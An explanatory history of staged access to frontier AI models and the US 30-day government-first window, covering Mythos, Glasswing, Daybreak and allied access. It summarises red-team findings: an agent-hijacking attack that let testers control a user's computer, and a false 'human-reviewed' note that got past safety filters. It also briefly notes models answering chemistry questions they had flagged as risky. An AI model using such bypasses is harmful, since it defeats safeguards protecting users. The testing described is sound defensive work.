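# Giving domestic agencies frontier AI models before allied partners: staggered access and its effects

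## How frontier AI models are released and who sees them first

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rarely release a new one to everyone at once. Their own staff test it first, then outside experts, then perhaps selected customers, and the public gets it last. This is called staged release. The order matters because a new model may be able to do things no earlier model could, and whoever gets it first has those abilities alone for a while.

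In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which offers US agencies up to 30 days with certain models before "other trusted partners" receive them. A staged release is domestic-first when the home government's agencies get a model before allied governments do. The American arrangement is voluntary on paper, but critics say it is effectively a mandate because developers cannot refuse in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray subtitled *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications".

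### From the laboratory to the public

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, alter it and remove its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests), and nobody can take it back. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore keep the weights of their leading models private and let other people send in questions and receive answers. Some developers publish the weights instead. The later stages of a release then happen at once, because governments, companies and criminals can all download these open-weight models on the same day.

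Testing of a closed model starts inside the company, where staff can work with the weights, the training data and versions without safeguards. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* list further steps: consulting outside specialists, testing how a model handles topics that the usage policy covers, and having independent organisations evaluate it.

Outside testers usually get less access than the developer's staff. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only query the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each word, and sometimes the ability to train it further on the tester's own data. White-box access covers everything, including the weights. Each level allows better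 testing than the one before but would make a theft more damaging. The three levels are meant for private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, but a developer has to make much the same choice when giving a government access.

A model's safeguards are separate from the tester's level of access. A tester without access to the weights may still query a "helpful-only" version, from which the developer has removed some or all of the refusals. Testing that version gives a better measure of the model's capabilities than testing the public version, where the results mostly reflect which requests the model refuses. Britain's testers work this way. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, noted that they had run Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol in configurations that neither company sells.

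Selected customers next receive a working model, which they use for their own business and test only incidentally. Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the best-known example. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), the company withheld the model from public release and shared a preview with 150 organisations in cyber defence. When the public gets access to a model, it normally has all its safeguards on.

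Government agencies can get access to a model at more than one of these stages, so saying only that an agency "has access" tells readers little. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) distinguished three ways an agency could have access: using the model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government environment, or receiving it for security testing.

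### The agencies involved

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the main US agency for signals intelligence and cyber operations. Its director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, oversees the defence of civilian federal networks. The order also directs it to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, to state and local authorities and to operators such as rural hospitals and community banks.

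The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is a White House office. Its director advises the NSA on which models to designate and helps design the framework for early access.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leads unclassified testing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In autumn 2026 it was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Most of the documents in this history use the name CAISI.

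Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to Hurel and colleagues, it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

The choice between the NSA and CAISI as lead tester affects how much anyone else learns. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and the agencies share results with developers only "as appropriate". CAISI has published some of its findings, but Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (June 2026) cited reports that it had been told to stop. However, NIST's page on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on June 16, 2026.

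### What early access is good for

Officials and commentators use "early access" to mean three different things, and much of the argument about delay is confused because they do not say which one they mean.

One purpose of early access is to give an agency time to test how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards hold, ideally while the developer can still change them. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the order as an "early look" that makes the government more aware of security risks. A benchmark that the company Scale AI built with CAISI illustrates the work. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and FedScoop reported that models often identified a question as risky but answered it anyway. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn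 widely circulated tests.

Early access also gives defenders time to use the model. A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the program's makers did not intend, such as read private files or take over the machine. A patch is a change to the program that closes the flaw. The maker has to write the patch and, for most software, each user then has to install it. The newest models find vulnerabilities quickly for both attackers and defenders, so a defender who gets the model first can search its own systems and patch them before attackers have the same tool. The order sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate this work.

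An agency that gets a model before others can use it for more than defence. The NSA has been trying out Mythos on US military networks. It has also been assessing how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One.

The last is the power to decide who gets the model next, including which banks or allies get a head start of their own. Under the order, developers can "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access. An official can exercise this power without running the model.

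A made-up release calendar shows how the three fit together. Suppose a developer finishes its internal tests at the end of February.

| Date | What happens | What the government gains |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The NSA and CAISI receive the model, including a version without safeguards | Time to evaluate |
| March 8 | CISA uses the model to search software on federal networks and reports 20 vulnerabilities to the software's makers | Time to use it for defence |
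| March 20 | Officials and the developer agree on a list of partners: four banks and two power companies, but no foreign testing institute | Power to decide who is next |
| March 31 | The listed companies receive the model | Nothing new; the companies start their own defensive work |
| April 30 | The public receives the model with safeguards on, and so does the foreign institute | Nothing new |

A bank on the list gets the model 30 days before a bank that is not. The foreign institute gets it 60 days after the NSA, too late to have any safeguard changed before launch. But if the software makers issue their patches on March 25, hospitals in the foreign institute's country can install them immediately, a month before anyone there has seen the model. Sharing the model's findings is therefore a separate decision from sharing the model. A government could also use its 30 days to evaluate the model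 and let the developer alone choose the partners.

### Testing agreements before 2026

Governments were testing unreleased models, with the developers' consent, well before the 2026 order. In Britain, companies agreed to pre-release testing at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies". But the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed to Politico's reporting that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the agreed access to their latest models, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Because the agreement was voluntary, the AI Security Institute could not compel them to provide it.

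The American agreements followed in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which the US institute would receive major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to give the companies feedback "in close collaboration" with its British counterpart.

The fullest accounts of what this meant in practice date from September 2025, when both companies described a year or so of work with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how one flaw was found and fixed. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and used it to learn how the system was built. The team later attacked the released version and found two vulnerabilities, which at first looked harmless because other protections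 stood in the way. CAISI then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, which it could do because the product was its own. Fixing a flaw in software that thousands of hospitals run for themselves would take longer.

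The British team worked on a different risk, misuse for biological weapons. From May 2025 it attacked the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, meeting OpenAI's engineers roughly every week until the two launches in July and August. OpenAI supplied helpful-only models and prototype safeguards, let the testers read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some of the vulnerabilities would have been much harder to find without those advantages, which ordinary attackers lack. By the end, a successful attack set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the person developing it.

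Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI a similar range of models, from unprotected to fully guarded. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a simple attack in which a false note claiming that a human had already reviewed the material could get it past the filters. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that the company rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards instead of patching the single vulnerability.

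These accounts come from the participants, who all wanted the partnership to continue, so the accounts are less likely to mention failures. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* endorse the companies' posts but add no test results. Still, the specific flaws and repairs are good evidence that early, deep access improved the products. Neither company described a rule that put one government's testers ahead of the other's.

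Other allies had no such place. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argued for keeping it that way by default. It classed pre-deployment access and pre-release test results as "high trust" information that the two institutes should not pass to the wider international network of AI safety institutes, though they might share it with particular allies. Wider sharing makes a leak more likely, and a company that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it.

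By May 2026 the American programme had grown. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also reported that officials had renegotiated the earlier agreements and completed more than 40 evaluations, some of models still unreleased. The new terms support testing in classified settings. Four months later, the parallel access of 2025 broke down for at least one model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that selected US organisations could use Claude Mythos 5.1, while AISI had not received it before release.

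### Requests, reviews and pre-clearance

In a request, an official asks a developer to do something, such as hand over a model early or hold back a launch, and the developer can legally refuse. In a review, an agency examines the model and reaches findings, but the developer can release it whatever the findings are. Under pre-clearance, a developer may not release a product until a government approves it, as with new medicines.

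Models were tested by agreement with their developers in 2024 and 2025. Britain still tests them this way, although eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not rule out legislation. Executive Order 14409 also offers a voluntary review and states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

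Critics doubt that the wording settles much. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), written about an earlier proposal a month before the order, cites China as a warning. China made internet platforms register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators then began to withhold approval until a model's politics satisfied them, which turned registration into licensing. Loesel argues that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it, but wants more voluntary testing by CAISI.

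Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected more narrowly to the order itself, saying that the NSA designates models using a secret test that developers can neither see nor contest. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense, he wrote that developers can decline to join the program but can't decline the designation.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised nearly the opposite concern, that major developers might decline to take part and leave gaps in coverage. If developers can refuse, the system may miss dangerous models. If they cannot, it is closer to pre-clearance than its text suggests, and critics are fair to call it "de facto licensing". A good test would be what happens to a developer that refuses and releases its model anyway. The White House finalised the framework in August 2026 but had not published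 it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared that September, so outsiders could not check what its terms provide for in that case.

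## Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, two months before Executive Order 14409, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a dangerous model that it said it did not plan to offer to the public. It instead gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Several of the later disputes over government-run access began with this release, when Anthropic was deciding who got the model.

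### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's staff started using an early version on February 24. In tests, the model found zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, and wrote working attacks on them, mostly without human help. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

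Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could block attackers and still let defenders work. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model and, once they worked, to release models of Mythos's class widely. Until then, defenders would have a head start, which Anthropic expected to be short because other developers would soon have similar models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Mythos Preview, states that the company's rules for handling dangerous models, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to restrict the model's release. Anthropic chose to do so on its own judgement and set no date for ending the restriction.

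Anthropic may not have made the decision to restrict the release alone. Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News the government was taking every step to keep people safe, "including Anthropic agreeing to hold back the public release" until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement mentions only "ongoing discussions" with US officials, and a source told RTÉ that the company had briefed senior officials before the launch. Hassett's remark could mean that the government asked Anthropic to hold back the release, or that officials approved of a plan Anthropic had already made.

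### The first partners

Anthropic named eleven launch partners, all with headquarters in the United States. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft run cloud services or make operating systems. Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia make chips and network equipment, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. The other two were the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them at launch. The NSA was among those with early access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting.

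The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work, so a bank could search its payment software for flaws but not use Mythos as a general office assistant. Anthropic expected partners to share what they learned with one another where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. It also paid for much of the early use, with up to $100 million in credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

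JPMorgan was the only bank that Anthropic named, but Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were all testing the model within a week, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Insurance Journal report. Bank of America had been in Glasswing from the start, according to a single source in *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain, 2026). Anthropic granted the access, but US officials also encouraged banks to use the model. On the day of the launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting in Washington and urged them to run it against their own systems.

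### Britain's test of the model

For most of the spring, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only organization outside the United States known to have access to Mythos Preview, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. The institute tested the model in April and published its findings.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to exploit weaknesses in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested Mythos on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a company network an attacker has to work through from one machine to the next. The range has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full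 takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos failed at another range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching that equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

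AISI cautioned that the simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but that its chances against a well-defended system were unknown. The model's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, so a tester with access only to the April version would have had outdated results within about a month.

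### Banks and governments that had to wait

Other governments could read AISI's results, but they could not use Mythos to check their own banks and networks. The Financial Times reported that many of them, along with foreign banks and regulators, lobbied for access to the model or at least for a briefing.

Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said on April 21 that all relevant institutions should have technology like Mythos "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). The central bank also argued that the EU should demand access because European banks without Mythos could not realistically test their systems against an attacker who had it, according to The Next Web. The European Commission received a technical briefing from Anthropic and was looking for a way to let European banks and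 companies test themselves with the model, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. Startmag reported that the European Central Bank acknowledged that euro area banks did not have Mythos.

British banks came closer to getting Mythos, at least nominally. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said on April 16 that British financial institutions would get the model "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Five days later, sources told Azhar and colleagues that access was days or weeks away and that security checks had to come first. In mid-July the big British lenders still had no date, Seers reported in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. Harriet Rees, a Starling Bank executive who advises the British finance ministry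 on AI, said the very few banks in Britain with the model were mainly the local operations of American lenders.

By July, formal US restrictions on the model accounted for part of the wait, but the White House had already intervened in late April. It told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes this opposition to security concerns and a shortage of computing power. Officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. If they were right, new partners would have competed for it with existing ones, including the NSA. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking with the government about bringing others in, according to Axios' *Washington has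 a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

The objection came about a week after the date White had promised, and may be one reason the British banks kept waiting. It was formally a request, and no published order backed it. Even so, Glasswing had only about 50 partners on May 22, according to Anthropic's progress report from that day, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, far faster than anyone could patch them.

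### The June expansion

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. The White House had opposed an expansion half that size in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the step followed several weeks of close work with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The government's reason for changing its position is not public.

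The new members came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in sectors that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic again published no names, but the Financial Times obtained some. Its list of newly added countries included Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and eight European countries, among them France and Germany.

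| Kind of organisation | Holders known by early June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banks | JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley |
| Financial infrastructure | Swift (international payments), Euroclear (settlement of securities trades), Intercontinental Exchange (owner of the New York Stock Exchange) |
| Communications and chips | SK Telecom, SK Hynix and Samsung, all South Korean |
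| Public and international bodies | NSA, Britain's AISI, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, NATO |

Much of this list comes from anonymous sources, and it leaves out most of the 200. The power and water companies are among those still unidentified. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share of the places went to American organisations.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, and offered Mythos Preview users an upgrade to Mythos 5. Fable 5 blocked some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The launch partners therefore had a Mythos-class model at least nine weeks before the public, and the members added in June had one a week before. Both groups still had access to stronger hacking abilities than the public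 did after Fable 5's release.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI faced the same problem a few weeks later and imposed fewer restrictions. Its GPT-5.5, which the Financial Times described as similar to Mythos in capability, was available to ordinary customers with safeguards on. OpenAI limited who could use its models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels of access with a known software flaw. The ordinary model refuses to write an attack that exploits the flaw. For a defender whom OpenAI has vetted, the model writes the attack but won't try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, writes the attack and tries it on a live system.

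On May 11 OpenAI named this work Daybreak. The launch partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, all already in Glasswing, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported on June 22 that the company had set up access partnerships in the past month with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions such as ENISA. By August individuals could apply as well as organisations. The top tier still mattered a great deal. The new GPT-5.6-Cyber model completed 95% of advanced hacking requests in OpenAI's own test, while the general model completed 2% even for vetted defenders, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

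### How a company's choice differed from a government's

Anthropic chose its partners by the reach of their software. It wrote that a successful attack on the code of any of the June members could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Glasswing did not give American agencies access first, as a domestic-first order would. The NSA had access to the model alongside private companies, and a British institute was testing it in the month of the launch.

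Anthropic's head start also had no fixed length. Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days, but Anthropic tied wider release to safeguards that did not yet exist, so partners could not know how long they had. That approach makes sense if the danger lies in the model's abilities, since the passage of time alone doesn't make a model safer. But it also left the company to judge when its own product was ready.

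Nationality clearly affected who got access, though it was not a stated criterion. Part of the American lead can be explained without favouritism, because American companies make much of the software that the whole world runs, and even a neutral test of reach would put many of them first. The banks are harder to explain this way. A successful attack on a large British or German bank could also do enormous damage, yet five American banks had Mythos in April and their European counterparts did not. The more likely causes are that US officials were urging American banks to use the model and then opposed a wider rollout. Anthropic also presented the project in national terms from the start, writing that "the US and its allies" had to keep a decisive lead in AI.

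Letting a company choose who gets access has its own weaknesses. The launch announcement told open-source maintainers how to apply, but Axios reported that other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic behind the scenes. Anthropic was also choosing among possible customers, and it had filed to go public the day before the June expansion. A government agency does not earn money from the partners it picks, but it may have other reasons to prefer some of them, and its selection process can be just as opaque.

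Anthropic replaced the lobbying with an application process in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access and the requirements for each. Security teams and individuals can apply for the lowest tier, and teams should hear back in two days. The highest tier, Specialized Access, gives the fullest version of Mythos to teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Existing Glasswing members move to this tier, which has no target time for decisions. Anthropic reviews every application for it "in collaboration with the US government", and the published requirements make no exception for foreign applicants, so American officials would take part in reviewing an application from a European grid operator.

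## The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, the same day Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. Until then, developers had chosen who got their models early, and officials had intervened through private requests. Section 3 of the order created a standing procedure that gives federal agencies access first and lets them help choose who gets it next. The section is less than a page long, and many later disputes concern matters it does not address.

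### How the procedure works

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the procedure, in consultation with NIST and several White House offices. They had to develop the classified hacking benchmark and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber abilities count towards that threshold, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone build a biological weapon would fall outside the procedure.

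The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and other defence officials. A developer can request one while still building the model.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The stated aims of the partners' early access are to promote "secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking.

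Section 3 of the order ends with a clause disclaiming mandatory licensing and preclearance. In a note to clients, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale concludes that the government has no veto and that developers still decide when to release. The section's wording supports this because it describes what developers "would be able to" do, so a developer that withholds a model breaks no rule in the order.

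### Two common misreadings

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) pointed out that the order has two stages. The government's 30-day window comes before the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners then have it before everyone else. If they have it for two months, the public could get it three months after the NSA. Many accounts instead describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, for instance, reported that the government would get the most advanced models "30 days before their public release". That would be the case only if the developer skipped the partner stage.

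The order allows "up to" 30 days and sets no minimum. An agency that finishes its tests in a week can let the developer proceed, and a developer that offers only ten days still meets the order's terms. The Congressional Research Service's list of possible gaps in the system includes a review too short to identify the risks.

### Whether allies are trusted partners

The order does not mention allied governments. Before the planned signing in May, a tech industry source told Axios it was unclear whether the window, then 90 days, would stop companies from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). The June text shortened the window to 30 days but did not resolve the question.

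If Britain's AI Security Institute counts as a trusted partner, it would get a covered model only after the American window closed, up to 30 days after the NSA, and US officials would have a say in whether it got the model at all. The institute tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2025 with no such wait, so becoming a "trusted partner" would leave it worse off than before.

If the institute is not a trusted partner, the order can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, it does not affect the institute. The window only has to come before release to trusted partners, so the developer could send the model to the institute and the NSA on the same day. On the other reading, the order requires developers to give access first to the government, then to trusted partners, then to everyone else, and the institute has to wait with the public.

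| Status of an allied testing institute | Earliest access | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted partner | When the US window closes, after at most 30 days | The developer and the US government |
| Outside the order | The same day as the NSA | The developer |
| Part of the public | At public release, with no limit on the wait | The developer, through its launch date |

The narrow reading fits the text well, because section 3 does not prohibit sharing a model with anyone. Many commentators nonetheless thought the order put the US government ahead of others. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described it as giving Washington access before any other organisation or country, on criteria that outsiders cannot see. It contrasted this with the EU's AI Act, a published law that specifies when European officials may demand information about a model or evaluate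 it.

Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, presumed in the centre's annotated text of the order (2026) that "trusted partners" was vague enough to include allies, but warned that they might have to keep pleading with Silicon Valley and Washington for the means to protect themselves. The stated aims of partner access also suit a bank or a power company better than a foreign testing institute. A developer that wants good relations with Washington may delay allies' access even if the order does not require it.

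### Why the window is 30 days

The administration first considered stricter rules. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials discussed a draft that would have required early access, and that some wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a senior adviser then alarmed the industry by comparing the plans to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) oversight of new medicines.

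LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* summarises Politico reporting that the administration had three main camps by late May. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions because foreign adversaries might use the models as weapons. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the president's former AI adviser, put innovation first. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to give the government a voluntary first look, and the order took this approach.

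The May draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, allowed a window of up to 90 days. The reporting does not identify who chose that number. Public arguments for a long window came mostly from people who doubted that defenders could do enough in a short one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026) questioned whether the shortened order did enough to help the government keep up with new models, and proposed standing access for selected federal teams, with the length varying by model and mission.

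In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), Raul Brens Jr. argued that slower institutions might struggle to prepare in 30 days, because Washington had needed about two months to coordinate a response after the Mythos announcement.

*Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) cites three people as saying that some in the industry wanted a 14-day window. They objected to 90 days, according to Michelle Nie at CNAS, because it did not fit their release schedules. Mythos Preview, for example, was first used inside Anthropic on February 24, and the Glasswing partners' access was announced 42 days later, on April 7. A 90-day window opening on February 24 would have lasted until May 25 and kept the model from the partners for almost seven more weeks. A 30-day window would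 have ended by April 7 if the agencies had received the model by March 8.

Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 but called off the ceremony a few hours before. Axios reported that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had all spoken to him since the previous evening. According to Cai and colleagues, Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating and that federal review would slow them down in the race with China. He also feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory. Their sources said the ceremony was also called off because several chief executives could not attend at short notice. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead.

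But the industry was divided. OpenAI supported the draft's general approach, and executives at several of the largest AI companies told officials that the White House could not put off an order forever, according to WIRED. Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the draft. Trump approved the new version on June 1, once he felt that enough of the industry would accept 30 days, and signed it the next day without a public ceremony.

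The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found two notable differences between the drafts. The window shrank from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce Secretary joined the officials the agencies must consult. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had pushed for the clause ruling out licensing. The draft Trump refused to sign already contained the same wording, so the clause was not a concession won in the last days of May.

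Breaking Defense reported that Sacks called the shorter window a "game changer" because developers could comply "without delaying new model releases". Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but lost overall, since Trump then signed practically the same document. Sacks's claim is plausible if the agencies test a model while its developer is still running its own tests, but less so if the developer must first wait weeks for the NSA to decide whether the model is covered.

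### Stated purposes and developers' secrets

The aims in the order's opening section are to harden government and private computer systems, protect American intellectual property from adversaries, and cultivate the country's "advanced AI-enabled capabilities". The section calls the policy an "America First cybersecurity effort" and does not list the security of allies as an aim.

The order does not specify what agencies should do with a model during the 30 days. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren describes the order as an attempt to give defenders a head start while temporarily keeping new abilities from adversaries. Jen Roberts, one of the experts in deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, also expected an offensive benefit, because the government would learn how well each model can carry out attacks before anyone outside government could use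 it.

Allies benefit from patches only if the NSA reports the flaws it finds. If the agency keeps a flaw secret for its own operations, allied users remain exposed to it and lack the model that could find it.

Developers risk losing secrets worth billions of dollars. The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (theft or leaks by staff), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirement on use may be the most important, because it could limit an agency to testing the model. The order does not define "appropriate." WilmerHale expected developers to negotiate over which materials they provide, how trade secrets and weights are handled, how long the window lasts and who the recipients are.

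Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, wrote that the window gives the federal government a copy of the model before release. That may happen, but the order refers only to "access", which a developer could provide through its own servers without handing over the weights.

Agencies would also need to protect their findings, because attackers could use a list of unpatched flaws. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. The Foundation for American Innovation cited reports that unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos through a third-party vendor. The order creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked from an agency would have to rely on a contract or another law to sue.

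### The clearinghouse's legal basis

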